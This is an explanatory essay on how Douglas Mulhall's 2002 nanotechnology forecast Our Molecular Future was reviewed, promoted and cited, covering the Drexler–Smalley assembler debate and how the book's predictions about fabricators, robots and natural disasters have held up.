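# How Douglas Mulhall's Our Molecular Future was received

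## What the book argued and the debate it joined

*Our Molecular Future: How Nanotechnology, Robotics, Genetics, and Artificial Intelligence Will Transform Our World* is a 2002 book by Douglas Mulhall about the technologies in its subtitle. Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Mulhall expected these technologies to transform the economy and perhaps the human species. He also thought people could use them to survive earthquakes, tsunamis, volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts, and nearly half of his chapters are about such disasters. The small surviving record of the book's reception consists of two full reviews, a few short notices, a radio appearance and some scholarly citations.

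### Author and publication

The book's jacket introduced Mulhall as a "sustainable development specialist and technology journalist." The publisher's longer biography says he had managed scientific institutes that pioneered water recycling and flood prevention, working with governments, research laboratories and multinational companies. He had also written for magazines, including *The Futurist* and *Nanotechnology* magazine. A short notice in *Publishers Weekly*, the American book trade's magazine, adds that he headed an environmental software consultancy. None of this was laboratory work on nanotechnology, a subject he came to as a journalist.

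Prometheus Books, of Amherst, New York, published the book in 2002. Sources disagree on the month and the length. Publishers Weekly gave April, 300 pages and a price of $28, while Simon & Schuster lists August 1 and 350 pages. The libraries of the University of Southern Indiana and the Wellcome Collection both list 392 pages, as did one reviewer. The library catalogs are more reliable on length, since librarians describe the printed copy and trade notices often give estimates. The catalogs record only the year, so the month remains uncertain.

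The cover suggests a survey of technology, but Mitchell Howe considered the work two books in one, as he wrote in a blog review, *'Our Molecular Future': Two Books In One*. By Howe's count, 10 of the 23 chapters concern natural catastrophe. "Part 2: Nature's Time Bombs" opens with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's ranking of existential risks (risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects). Earthquakes, volcanoes and tsunamis then take up much of the next 90 pages. A discussion of global connectivity and a few visions of nanotechnological defenses connect this material to the chapters on technology.

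The two halves do overlap in places. On page 251, which Howe quotes, Mulhall asks, "What happens to land prices when owners can construct palatial homes at low cost?" He then asks what happens to real estate if a tsunami puts the coastline under water.

Mulhall wrote for lay readers. In a note on sources, he explained that he had worked mostly from material "one step removed from the highly technical realm of scientific journals," so that readers could follow it up themselves. The drawback is that many of the book's claims about current science rest on press reports. Howe, who had probably read many of the same articles, complained that Mulhall left out circumstances that made the advances far less impressive.

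### The argument

Mulhall's case has five steps:

1. Genetics, robotics, artificial intelligence and nanotechnology are advancing together and converging.

2. Fabricating machines in the home will make most goods nearly free.

3. Robots will come to think for themselves, and people will have to decide what rights to give them.

4. Very large natural disasters recur more often than people assume.

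5. Molecular machines could defend people against those disasters, which is a reason to develop them despite their risks.

Mulhall called the four technologies GRAIN, for genetics, robotics, artificial intelligence and nanotechnology. He spelled out the abbreviation in an article for *The Futurist*, which Foresight Institute's *Coping with our extreme environment* quotes. Nanotechnology is the main driver among the four. According to the description from the book's publisher, Prometheus, nanotechnology and robotics shrink computing to the scale of a nanometer, a billionth of a meter, and raise its power enormously, which leads genetics, robotics and artificial intelligence to converge. Prometheus also promises machines that scour the arteries to prevent heart disease, but its description is advertising copy and reflects what the publisher wanted to sell as much as what Mulhall wrote.

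The home fabricator is the most concrete of the predictions. Publishers Weekly likens it to an ink jet printer, describing a desktop device that would cost almost nothing to run and could make any three-dimensional object its owner wanted. Mulhall told an American radio audience in January 2003 that such devices would grow out of "rapid prototype" machines improved by nanotechnology. Societies used to scarcity would then face an "economy of overabundance," according to *Nanotech in Leaps and Bounds* (2003), Coast to Coast AM's summary of the interview. The question about land prices would remain, since a machine that makes cheap houses does not make more coastline to put them on. Other futurists had similar expectations, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecast in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* that people would be able to make virtually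 any product for pennies per pound.

Mulhall also argued that nanotechnology would increase computing power so much that engineers could soon build robots capable of independent thought, emotional response and reproduction. He called these robots a new species, *Robo sapiens*, and expected a dispute over "robot rights." He went further on the radio, saying "We may be the stepping stone to an entirely new type of species," one that might live alongside humans or replace them. He thought the change could come suddenly, perhaps within 50 years.

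According to the publisher's description, Mulhall stresses that climate changes, earthquakes and asteroid collisions are real threats rather than sensationalists' nightmares, and that human activity causes few of them. He suggests they may belong to natural cycles that repeat more often than people had thought possible. Publishers Weekly listed tsunamis large enough to flood the entire east coast of North America among the threats he considered most pressing.

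The defenses he proposed vary widely in ambition. He described to the radio audience a tsunami warning system spread across the ocean floor. *New technologies vs. mega-disasters*, a brief magazine article about his ideas, describes how very strong carbon nanotubes and faster tunneling methods would together produce high-speed transcontinental tunnels, which could double as evacuation routes in a flood. The *Futurist* article added robotic work crews, rapid-escape vehicles and "disaster-proof people." His argument is hard to assess as a whole because the case for a warning system, which needs better sensors and a way to lay them, doesn't support the case for disaster-proof people, who would need a transformed biology.

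The fifth step turns the forecasts into a recommendation. Mulhall knew that the public might recoil from untested technologies, but he answered that people may need them to "win the race against nature's next onslaught." Publishers Weekly presented this as a belief that the technology was humanity's only means of defense. Mulhall was more careful in his own surviving statements, telling the World Future Society, a futurists' association, that "for the first time in history we might be gaining the tools" to adapt. Either way, the recommendation holds only if the disasters are likely enough to matter and the machines arrive in time without bringing a greater danger of their own. Howe mainly disputed the last condition.

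### Drexler's molecular machines

These machines go back to K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular science book that gave nanotechnology its first wide audience. Drexler built on the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 suggestion that people might one day arrange matter atom by atom. His central proposal, which he later called molecular manufacturing, was to build products with machines that position individual molecules. A machine would hold a reactive fragment of a molecule and bring it to a chosen point on the workpiece at the right angle, where a chemical bond would fix it in place. Repeating this step enough times would produce an object with every atom in its planned place. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, a chapter from a later book by Drexler and two co-authors, illustrates the idea with an automated factory that has conveyor belts and robot arms but is a million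 times smaller and a million times faster than an ordinary one.

Drexler called the basic machine an "assembler." It could in principle build almost anything that natural law permits, including copies of itself. His chief evidence that such machines are possible was that living cells already contain complex molecular machinery that builds things and reproduces. This shows only that some molecular machines can exist, and many chemists doubted that engineers could make general-purpose ones from other materials.

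Drexler's best-known disaster scenario, gray goo, also depends on self-copying. In it, assemblers escape control and copy themselves using living matter as raw material until, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004), they have destroyed the environment and all human life with it. By the Foresight Institute's own account, the idea became a major obstacle to scientists taking Drexler seriously, because they did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible.

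Drexler and others later concluded that swarms of free-moving assemblers were an inefficient way to manufacture anything. They favored a desktop device about the size of a microwave oven that would turn purified chemicals into finished products. Mulhall's home fabricator looks much like this later design, which does not need machines that reproduce in the wild, but his most ambitious disaster defense, a plan to tame a giant volcanic eruption, does. The book therefore contains both the safer and the more dangerous version of Drexler's idea, and a reader can accept the fabricator without accepting the volcano plan.

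### The Singularity and transhumanism

The Singularity was one of two further ideas that shaped how futurists read a book like Mulhall's. It is a predicted point at which machines exceed human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge popularized it in 1993. He begins his argument in the essay *Technological Singularity* with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas humans can test possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at far higher speed would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals. Vinge expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control."

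It is hard to establish how much of this Mulhall adopted. A blog summary, *Douglas Mulhall's Our Molecular Future* (2025), treats the Singularity as central to his discussion and cites the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of Garry Kasparov as a sign of how quickly machines can overtake people. Howe, who had read the book closely, thought other futurists had taken the idea much more seriously. The two readings are compatible, because Mulhall could give the Singularity a prominent place and still write disaster chapters in which recognizable humans go on living in threatened coastal cities. Howe saw the inconsistency in those chapters.

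Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. José Luis Cordeiro (2003), writing as a sympathizer in *Future Life Forms among Posthumans*, described its premise as the belief that the human species marks the beginning of human evolution and not its end. Mulhall covered some of the same subjects, including successor species and neural implants, but that does not mean he wanted these changes.

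### The public for such a book

In 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research program, and the White House titled its press release "Leading to the Next Industrial Revolution." The philosopher Joachim Schummer traced what followed in a paper for Schummer and Baird's *Nanotech Challenges, Part I* (2004). Most of the scientists who worked under the new label were doing chemistry, materials science or electronics, and the chemists among them openly distanced themselves from Drexler. They still borrowed some of his grand language when they described their projects to the public. Congress also borrowed from it in the nanotechnology act that President Bush signed in December 2003. The act called for a study of self-replicating machines, enhanced human intelligence and artificial intelligence, which are nearly the same topics Mulhall covered.

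Newspapers offered little on such themes. Schummer sorted 160 news articles on nanotechnology from December 2003 to June 2004 and found that almost 72 percent were about money, in the form of business, politics (mostly funding) and research grants. Under 6 percent dealt with visions of the future, which readers found in books instead. In *Reading nano*, Schummer (2005) examined which titles people bought together and inferred that the public passed over general introductions by scientists and science journalists in favor of forecasts and visionary works, many of them by software entrepreneurs and business consultants. Purchases do not show what buyers thought of the books, and both sets of data postdate Mulhall's book, but they suggest that a market existed for what he had written.

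Mulhall also had ties to the Foresight Institute, which was founded in 1986, alongside *Engines of Creation*, to promote that book's ideas. The institute ran conferences, awarded prizes and from May 2000 kept a blog, Nanodot. When it publicized his *Futurist* article, it named him as a Senior Associate, a member who had pledged five years of support. It also complained that the magazine was still available only on paper.

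## Who reviewed, promoted and read the book

Prometheus Books advertised *Our Molecular Future* to this public by comparing it with Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock*, the 1970 bestseller about people who cannot keep up with rapid change. The blurb on Simon & Schuster's page says Mulhall's book would be to the 21st century what Toffler's was to the 20th. Both books are about coping with rapid change. The blurb asks what will happen to readers' jobs, health care and investments, and the full version on the bookseller Tertulia's page promises them better financial security "despite greatly accelerated obsolescence." This advertising is not evidence of how readers responded.

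Some of the early notices probably drew on the same publicity. The blurb says that Mulhall "describes the exponential changes that are about to be wrought" by nanotechnology and robots. Publishers Weekly's *Spring Hardcovers 2002 Science* (2002) gave the book one line, saying that it "describes the exponential changes that are about to take place." The late-night American radio program Coast to Coast AM introduced Mulhall with nearly the same sentence as the blurb, but with "may be" in place of "are about to be." Notices like these show that the publicity reached editors and producers, who need not have read the book.

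### Articles and abstracts

The Foresight Institute's notice of Mulhall's *Futurist* article, "Preparing for Armageddon: How We Can Survive Mega-Disasters," was about the author and did not mention the book. The article appeared in a May–June issue. The institute gave no year, but its blog began in May 2000, so the notice dates from then or later. The institute called Mulhall a "Senior Associate," a title it gave to people who had pledged money. It used the same title for Mark Muhlestein, who had written in to point out a news summary. The title shows that Mulhall supported the institute, not that the institute had judged his work.

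Mulhall promoted the book himself in an article for *The Futurist*, a magazine whose readers already liked forecasts. Coast to Coast AM's undated program note, *Colliding into the future*, describes the article, in which he said that several developments he had forecast had already happened by the time the book reached the shops.

The World Future Society, which published *The Futurist*, also ran *Future Survey*, a periodical that summarized new books. The journal *foresight*, which has no connection with the institute, reprinted a shortened version of *Future Survey*'s abstract. Bezold (2002), in *Publications*, described the book in more detail than either full review did, but offered no opinion of it. The abstract divides the book into three parts, on technology, natural disasters and what people should do about both.

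It also gives a good idea of the book's first part. In Mulhall's "snapshots" of the future, universal units replace the dollar and the euro, unemployment soars, and robots help to build the first supersonic tunnel across the world. World population reaches 15 billion, a figure that includes the robots. Upgraded humans, whom Mulhall called *Homo provectus*, have prosthetics attached to their nervous systems.

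The third part had a more political side, which the two reviews hardly mention. According to Bezold, Mulhall wanted to redefine "sustainable development" to include defenses against known natural risks. He also proposed principles for developing risky technologies, including getting a more accurate picture of past natural catastrophes, favoring scientific freedom over intellectual property restrictions, and redesigning democracy for artificial intelligence.

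### On the radio

Mulhall could explain himself at much greater length on the radio. Art Bell, for years the best-known host of Coast to Coast AM, interviewed him on February 26, 2005, in a broadcast that lasted 2 hours and 54 minutes, according to Art Bell Archive's *Nanotechnology* (2005). They talked about molecular assemblers, medicine, quantum computing and clean energy. Bell read from an editorial about a $127 billion Pentagon project to create artificial soldiers. Mulhall described "smart dust," military robots so small that they float in the air, and estimated when working assemblers would arrive. The program's own summary, Coast to Coast AM's *Nanotechnology* (2005), also lists solar paint and the collapse of the patent system.

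The two summaries differ on what worried Mulhall most. Coast to Coast AM reports that he thought gray goo was not feasible and that engineered viruses "pose one of the greatest risks," because a few people with fairly primitive equipment could make them. Art Bell Archive reports that he thought the economic disruption caused by desktop manufacturing was a greater danger than runaway machines, since it could make entire industries obsolete overnight. He could easily have said both in nearly three hours. Bell pressed the case that gray goo was a danger, arguing that it needed only somebody willing to die in order to kill a lot of people.

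Neither summary gives the book's title or records what Bell thought of it. The interview shows that a popular host was interested in Mulhall, more than in the book, almost three years after it came out. Art Bell Archive's *Douglas Mulhall* lists other interviews with Bell in July 2002, September 2003 and October 2015, and connects Mulhall's appearances with the ideas in *Our Molecular Future*.

Coast to Coast AM invited Mulhall many more times under other hosts, and it twice lists a repeat of the July 2002 interview. His subject changed over the years, with several of the later programs covering heart disease. One program paired him with a guest who spoke about UFOs and cryptids (animals whose existence is unproven). An invitation to the program was therefore no sign of scientific standing, but it did bring his ideas to people who would not have read a futurists' journal.

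### An award and two reading lists

*Our Molecular Future* was a finalist in the Science category of the Independent Publisher Book Awards in 2003, according to Independent Publisher's *2003 medalists* (2003). The winner was *That's the Way the Cookie Crumbles*, and the other finalist was *Copper and Bronze in Art*. An Australian bookseller's page lists Mulhall's book as "Commended", but the official results for the category list only a winner and finalists, so "finalist" is correct.

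The honor's significance is harder to judge. That year, 952 publishers entered 1,545 titles in 52 categories, an average of about 30 per category. The organizers did not say how many science books they received or why they honored this one. The winner and finalists also have so little in common that the judges' criteria are hard to guess.

The warmest praise came from Nanotechnology Now, a news website about the field. It put the book second in a list of ten headed "Got Nanotechnology? If not, read this," and its *Nanotechnology Books* calls the first two titles "a must read." *The Next Big Thing Is Really Small*, a business guide by Jack Uldrich and Deb Newberry, came first, and Drexler's *Engines of Creation* came third.

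The website also helped sell the books by linking each title to the bookseller Barnes & Noble, and its editors said they had based the list on the most popular books available. They were a little less enthusiastic about Mulhall's book when they chose the year's best. Nanotechnology Now's *Best Books* (2003) lists it as one of nine non-fiction runners-up, behind three winners. The runners-up also included *Engines of Creation* and other books from the 1980s and 1990s, so Mulhall was competing with the standard works on nanotechnology as well as new ones.

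The Foresight Institute eventually included *Our Molecular Future* in its reading list, *Nanotechnology for the General Reader*, alongside Drexler's books and an article by the novelist Michael Crichton. According to the list, the institute's newsletter, *Foresight Update*, had reviewed the book. Nanotechnology Now also linked to a review. People already enthusiastic about nanotechnology therefore paid the book more attention than the two full reviews alone would suggest, and they were willing to recommend it to beginners.

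No review has turned up on KurzweilAI.net, Ray Kurzweil's website, or in *Library Journal*, which does not mean that neither ran one.

### The Publishers Weekly review

Booksellers and librarians use *Publishers Weekly* to decide what to stock, so a review there could matter to a small publisher. Its review of *Our Molecular Future* is a single unsigned paragraph, most of which describes Mulhall's predictions. The reviewer mentions the desktop fabricator, the thinking robots, and cars and clothes that change color when their owner speaks. The reviewer offers little praise, crediting Mulhall with "exuberance" and calling his ideas entertaining.

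The exuberance did not fully make up for what the reviewer called "repetitiveness and lack of specificity." The reviewer aimed this complaint particularly at the argument that nanotechnology will bring huge gains in computing power, which will soon lead to robots that think independently, respond emotionally and reproduce. It is reasonable to ask for detail here. More computing power might help a machine to reason, but it doesn't explain why the machine would have emotions. To reproduce, a robot would also have to gather materials and build a working copy of itself. The reviewer evidently found that Mulhall had not explained how each of these steps would happen.

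The reviewer concluded that Mulhall's musings "seem more science fiction than science" and are "not particularly thought provoking." The second remark is arguably harsher, since plenty of science fiction makes people think. The reviewer didn't have space to defend either remark and didn't point to any scientific error. The reviewer also hinted at doubt about the disasters by referring to what Mulhall "claims" are the most pressing threats, but didn't explain it.

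### Howe's review

Mitchell Howe's much longer review of *Our Molecular Future* appeared on a blog in December 2004. Howe's profession and training are unknown, but the review shows that Howe followed science news and knew the work of other futurists, since it recommends Damien Broderick, Hans Moravec and "even Kurzweil" as deeper thinkers about the Singularity. Unlike the critic at Publishers Weekly, Howe did not mind bold speculation and would have liked more of it in the chapters on natural disasters.

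Howe's main complaint about the style was that the survey of technology is a "barrage of unelaborated proclamations" that sound like headlines from popular technology magazines. Examples include the statements that scientists can stop light and speed it up again, and that satellites in orbit can repair themselves. Howe accepted that both statements were true but objected to what they left out.

Howe also found that Mulhall jumped ahead to the future while still writing in the present tense, so an inattentive reader could lose track of which period he was describing. This is a serious fault in a book of forecasts, because a reader who cannot tell an existing device from a predicted one cannot judge how far the prediction goes beyond what engineers can already do.

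Howe thought the endnotes read like an uncleared cache of Google News's science and technology section. Mulhall used such sources so that lay readers could follow them up, which was reasonable, as most people would find a news story easier to get and understand than a journal article. But this only partly answers the complaint, because if a news story leaves out an important limitation, readers who look it up will not find the limitation there either.

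Howe's evidence is also incomplete. Howe "can almost guarantee" that the missing circumstances matter but does not describe them for the stopped light or the satellites, so readers have to take this part of the criticism on trust. It gains some support from Publishers Weekly, whose reviewer had complained more than two years earlier about missing detail in a different part of the argument.

Howe saw some advantages in the journalistic approach, calling the illustrations "numerous and eye-catching" and finding that the many short, subdivided chapters make a long book less intimidating. Howe recommended it, half seriously, to people who enjoy reading about giant waves or who want to catch up on a decade of technology headlines, provided that they "Google for the fine print." Howe advised anyone who wanted a rational analysis of the risks of the coming decades to look elsewhere.

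### Buyers

Schummer's study of books bought together gives some idea of who else might have read Our Molecular Future. In his network analysis, each book is a point, and a line joins two books when the same customers tend to buy both, so books that share a readership form clusters. Combining this with a traditional analysis of the books' content let Schummer distinguish several kinds of reader. The method shows how books are related, but not how many people read any one of them.

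Expert readers connected nanotechnology with other fields of science and engineering. Schummer found that the broader public connected it with visions in which the distinction between humans and machines disappears, a theme Mulhall had covered at length. For many of these buyers, nanotechnology seemed to be their first intense contact with science and technology. That makes Howe's complaint about omitted circumstances more important, because such readers would be the least able to supply the missing details.

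Schummer also found that readers still cared about the difference between non-fiction and science fiction, although authors who wrote across the two genres were increasingly blurring it. The Publishers Weekly verdict would therefore have mattered to these buyers.

It is unclear whether *Our Molecular Future* was among the books in Schummer's data, but the Nanotechnology Now list fits his finding that the public preferred forecasts and business guides to introductions by scientists. A business guide and Mulhall's forecast are at the top, while *Nanotechnology: A Gentle Introduction to the Next Big Idea*, which the chemist Mark Ratner wrote with Daniel Ratner, is in tenth place. The list is weak evidence, since the website's editors chose the order and published no sales figures.

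### Scholars

At least two journal articles on the social and ethical side of nanotechnology cite the book. One, a 2006 article on teaching nanotechnology ethics to undergraduates, includes it among more than 100 references, which appear to be numbered in order of citation. Mulhall's book comes between two publications on "converging technologies," a phrase for the merging of nanotechnology with biology, computing and other fields. The author therefore probably cited it as an example of that idea, which is close to what Mulhall meant by GRAIN.

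A 2009 article on how nanotechnology might shift power between citizens, governments and corporations also lists the book in its bibliography, alongside works by enthusiasts such as Drexler, works by critics, and official reports. The list is alphabetical, so the book's place in it does not show why it was cited. In both cases the book is one item in a long list, and such a citation does not mean that the scholar agreed with Mulhall or relied on him for facts.

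The Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity, an American research center, also lists the book in a bibliography. The entry reproduces the publisher's description, including the comparison to *Future Shock*.

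## Were its predictions forecasts or science fiction

The "science fiction" verdict on *Our Molecular Future* could mean that Mulhall's machines are physically impossible, or that they are possible but much further off than he believed. It could also mean that he was right about both the machines and their timing but gave readers too little reason to believe him.

*Our Molecular Future* was written as a forecast. Schummer (2004), in *Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology*, distinguished science fiction authors, who say openly that they invent their stories, from visionary engineers, who make claims about a likely future. Mulhall did the latter, so if a machine he predicted fails to appear, that counts against him in a way it would not against a novelist.

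### Whether anyone could build an assembler

Mulhall's largest promises depended on Drexler's assembler, and from 2001 to 2003 Drexler argued in public with Richard Smalley about whether such a machine could exist. Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene.

Smalley began the dispute in *Scientific American* in September 2001 by arguing that a single assembler would be too slow to make anything useful. He assumed it could place a billion atoms a second. At that rate, it would need about 19 million years to place the roughly 6 × 10²³ atoms in twelve grams of carbon. Assemblers would therefore first have to make huge numbers of copies of themselves.

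He then gave two reasons why they could not work at all:

- **Fat fingers.** The atoms in a chemical reaction all affect one another, so a machine would have to control many of them at once, using many arms. The arms are themselves made of atoms, and they would not all fit into a space about a nanometer wide.

- **Sticky fingers.** An atom would tend to bond to the arm carrying it, so the arm often could not release it in the right place.

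Drexler and seven co-authors replied later that year that many reactions involve only two reactants. They said a machine could fix one to a surface and bring up the other on a single tip, much as researchers already moved molecules with the extremely fine needle of a scanning tunneling microscope. They accepted that stickiness would spoil some reactions but saw no reason to think it would spoil them all. They also said Drexler had proposed a million placements a second, a thousandth of Smalley's figure. This correction makes a lone assembler even less practical, though it supports their complaint that Smalley was criticizing a different machine.

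Their best example was the ribosome, which joins amino acids into proteins in living cells, following the order that genetic instructions specify. The ribosome has neither problem, so neither can be a fundamental barrier to molecular assembly. Mulhall used the same example on the radio in 2005, calling ribosomes early versions of assemblers that already exist in nature, according to the Art Bell Archive's *February 26, 2005* (2025).

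Smalley answered this in the final exchange, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003. He agreed that something like a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but said that the known examples work in water and that living things cannot make steel, copper or silicon crystals. He asked what chemistry would do the same job without water. An assembler that worked like a ribosome could not make most of the products Mulhall expected from a home fabricator.

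Drexler replied that his design was mechanical and needed neither enzymes nor a solvent, because holding the reactants in position would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought pushing molecules together this way would usually give the wrong product. He accused Drexler of living "in a pretend world where atoms go where you want" (quoted in Khushf 2004, *The Ethics of Nanotechnology*).

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since the ribosome shows that molecular assembly is possible. Smalley's later question was harder, and Drexler did not answer it with a worked-out set of reactions. Steven Edwards pointed out in *The Nanotech Pioneers* (2006) that Drexler described a manipulator arm of four million atoms in his technical book, *Nanosystems*, without saying which atoms they were or how to put them together. Kurzweil nevertheless declared Drexler the winner.

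Other specialists took positions in between. The chemist George Whitesides, whom Schummer quotes, rejected the assembler as a workable strategy but allowed that self-copying structures might eventually emerge, probably as chemical systems as complex as primitive bacteria. In late 2006 the National Research Council, which advises the American government, noted that work on molecular manufacturing had mainly produced "abstract models" and called for experiments, as The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* reports. Calling the physics "science fiction" in 2002 was therefore too strong, though many chemists would have agreed with that verdict.

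Mulhall seems to have understood that the assembler was far from laboratory practice. In September 2003 he told Bell that real progress was coming through chemistry rather than from picking up single atoms, according to the Art Bell Archive's *September 28, 2003*. His examples included stain-resistant fabrics, longer-lasting tennis balls and invisible sunscreen.

### What evidence the book gave

Schummer attributed the grand visions in popular books on nanotechnology to the software engineers and computer scientists who had led the way in developing them, such as Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, Ralph Merkle and Marvin Minsky. They wrote for lay readers about subjects outside their own profession, so no scientific community pressed them to support their claims with evidence.

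Schummer did not discuss Mulhall, who was a journalist, but much of the argument fits him. Mulhall had to satisfy a publisher and the general public, not the journal referees who would have judged whether a chemist's proposal for a home fabricator relied on plausible reactions. This helps explain how the book could be published with the gaps its reviewers noticed, but it does not make any particular prediction false.

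Scientists also made large promises. Schummer observed that funding bodies expected research to have social benefits, so researchers had to describe benefits nobody could guarantee. Smalley said in 1995 that the list of things nanotechnology could do read "like much of the Christmas Wish List of our civilization." But Smalley had also published experiments that other chemists could check.

Mulhall defended his reliability mainly by pointing to forecasts that he said had already come true. Coast to Coast AM lists four from his *Futurist* article: super-strong building materials called aerogels, the malaria genome, the discovery of "nanobacteria," and computers that outperform stockbrokers. Two of the four were still hopes. The genome "may lead" to a vaccine, and the nanobacteria suggested that heart disease "may be" a treatable infection. None of the four involved an assembler. They are some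 evidence that technology was moving quickly, but they hardly bear on whether a desktop machine would one day make houses and computers for almost nothing.

### The case for writing early

The best defense of a book like Mulhall's is that societies need time to prepare. Ira Bennett and Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University complained in 2006 that nanotechnology had a fifteen-year head start on serious thinking about how to govern it. Khushf also saw an advantage in debating the radical possibilities, since almost everyone expected nanotechnology to have large long-term effects and anticipating them was important.

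This kind of thinking doesn't require a finished design either. A free fabricator's effect on wages, patents or the price of land would depend on what it could make and what it cost to run, and hardly at all on which atoms were in its arm. Mulhall's question about land prices is a good one even if Smalley was right. Schummer thought most nanotechnology fiction was useful in a similar way, because it made readers think about radical change without giving them simple answers.

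The New Atlantis argued in 2007 that such scrutiny had come too early. Bioethics had begun with existing medical practices, whereas the new "nanoethics" was largely about machines that might prove impossible. This focus also drew attention away from ordinary nanoscale materials, which a great many laboratories were working on. Khushf knew of only one company, Zyvex, with the stated goal of building assemblers. In 2002, the year Mulhall's book came out, the Rice University researcher Vicki Colvin reported that her team had found no toxicology studies devoted to synthetic nanomaterials. Mulhall later took up this more immediate problem, discussing particles from car tires and consumer products in an interview that the Art Bell Archive (2015) describes.

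The defense is enough for Mulhall's discussion of what would follow from such machines, but not for his advice to build them, because that advice depends on when they will work.

### Mulhall's dates

The publisher's description of *Our Molecular Future* places its color-changing cars and desktop factories in the "not-so-distant future," a timeframe too vague to be proven wrong. Mulhall gave his clearest dates in radio interviews, and they may not appear in the book.

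On Coast to Coast AM in February 2005, Mulhall reportedly estimated that assemblers could be working within fifteen to twenty years. The estimate comes from a description, not a transcript, that the Art Bell Archive published with the recording in 2025. It does not appear in the show's own summary.

Other forecasters were about as hopeful. Drexler suggested in 1994 that people counting on the benefits of nanotechnology should plan on 20 years, and people worried about a competitor on 10. Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that advanced nanotechnology would most likely arrive in 2025. In 2013 the science historian James Burke expected kits for a "nano-fabricator" to spread around the world from 2040. James Lewis collected these forecasts for the Foresight Institute in about 2018 and wondered whether the technology would always seem about 20 years away.

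Lewis, who wanted it to succeed, saw no sign that anyone was close to perfecting such a device, though he did see promising progress toward "early, very limited, prototypes." Laboratories may have advanced since then, but 2025 has passed and households do not own machines that build almost anything from molecules. Mulhall's estimate was wrong if he meant a general-purpose assembler, but it is harder to judge if a limited laboratory device would have counted.

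Mulhall came closer with rapid prototyping machines, which he expected to lead to fabricators. They did develop into 3D printers that people can keep at home, but these printers shape plastic and other materials in bulk, and they have not brought about an economy of overabundance.

His shorter-term forecasts were not much more accurate. According to Coast to Coast AM's 2005 summary, he expected solar paint to reach shops by 2006, but in 2013 Burke still described spray-on solar cells as part of the distant future. In 2015 Mulhall thought nanoparticle research might make it possible to reverse heart disease by 2020, but no general cure had arrived by then. His 2003 forecast of a leap to a post-human species by 2053 cannot be judged yet.

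### Artificial intelligence

The first sentence of *Our Molecular Future* describes ASIMO, a four-foot humanoid robot, climbing to the podium of the New York Stock Exchange in February 2002 and pressing the button that rang the opening bell. The event was real, but a robot that can climb stairs and press a button is poor evidence that robots will soon think for themselves.

Mulhall's forecast about machine intelligence has held up better than his forecast about manufacturing. In July 2002 he discussed the possibility that machines would surpass human intelligence by 2030, according to the Art Bell Archive's *July 10, 2002*. The date was not unusual among futurists. Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came after 2030, according to *Exploring the ‘Singularity’*, in Writings by Ray Kurzweil.

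Schummer, by contrast, wrote in 2004 that visions of artificial intelligence had "slowly died" because of technical problems and misconceptions about human intelligence. That judgment has held up poorly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. But machines are still unreliable at some things people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) found that the five best models averaged 86 percent on simple questions when they had to answer consistently. Whether machines have surpassed human intelligence therefore depends on the task, and Mulhall's date is still four years away.

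The book deserves less credit for its account of how AI would advance, which relied on nanotechnology. Today's models run on chips with features measured in nanometers, so nanotechnology in the broad sense did help, but molecular assemblers did not build those chips. Much of the progress also came from training software on huge amounts of text, a method Mulhall is not known to have predicted.

Mulhall was right to expect an argument about rights. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic, which had said it was highly uncertain whether its models had moral status, announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty toward them. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026). Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists the same month that giving such systems rights or legal personhood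 could obscure human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (October 2026).

These disputes are about software that people talk to, not Mulhall's *Robo sapiens*. Even so, "robot rights," which Publishers Weekly put in quotation marks in 2002, has become a practical question before the desktop fabricator has reached the market.

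## Natural disasters or new technology: which risk comes first

Mulhall's case for molecular machines rests on the threat of natural disasters as well as on forecasts about technology. Large earthquakes, eruptions and asteroid impacts will happen again whatever engineers build, and he thought a society that gave up powerful technology would leave itself exposed to them. Howe did not deny that such disasters recur, but thought advanced technology was fast becoming the greater danger.

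### The case for preparing against nature

Rare events become almost certain over a long enough period. Bill McGuire, a professor of geophysical hazards at University College London, made this point in 2005, and Utne Reader's *Flirting with Disaster* used his research to list the catastrophes to expect. One of these, a tsunami up to ten times bigger than the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, happens about once every 10,000 years. If a disaster has a chance p of happening in any one year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this tsunami, that is about 1 percent in a century, 63 percent in 10,000 years and more than 99 percent in 50,000 years.

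Others shared Mulhall's view that people neglect these hazards. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2014) complained that when modern societies imagine the future, they seem to fear only dangers they create, such as robots and runaway nanotechnology. Mani, Erwin and Johnson argue in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that the risks from large eruptions and impacts have grown in the modern world. This is plausible even if such events are no more frequent than before, because more people now live in their path.

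Asteroids give the best example of what a society might lose by giving up technology. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) thought that people who spotted an approaching asteroid in time would have a good chance of diverting it with a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb. A society that had renounced dangerous technology altogether would have neither the rocket nor the bomb. In July 2002, Mulhall discussed a more exotic defense, using nanotechnology to take an incoming asteroid apart, according to the Art Bell Archive.

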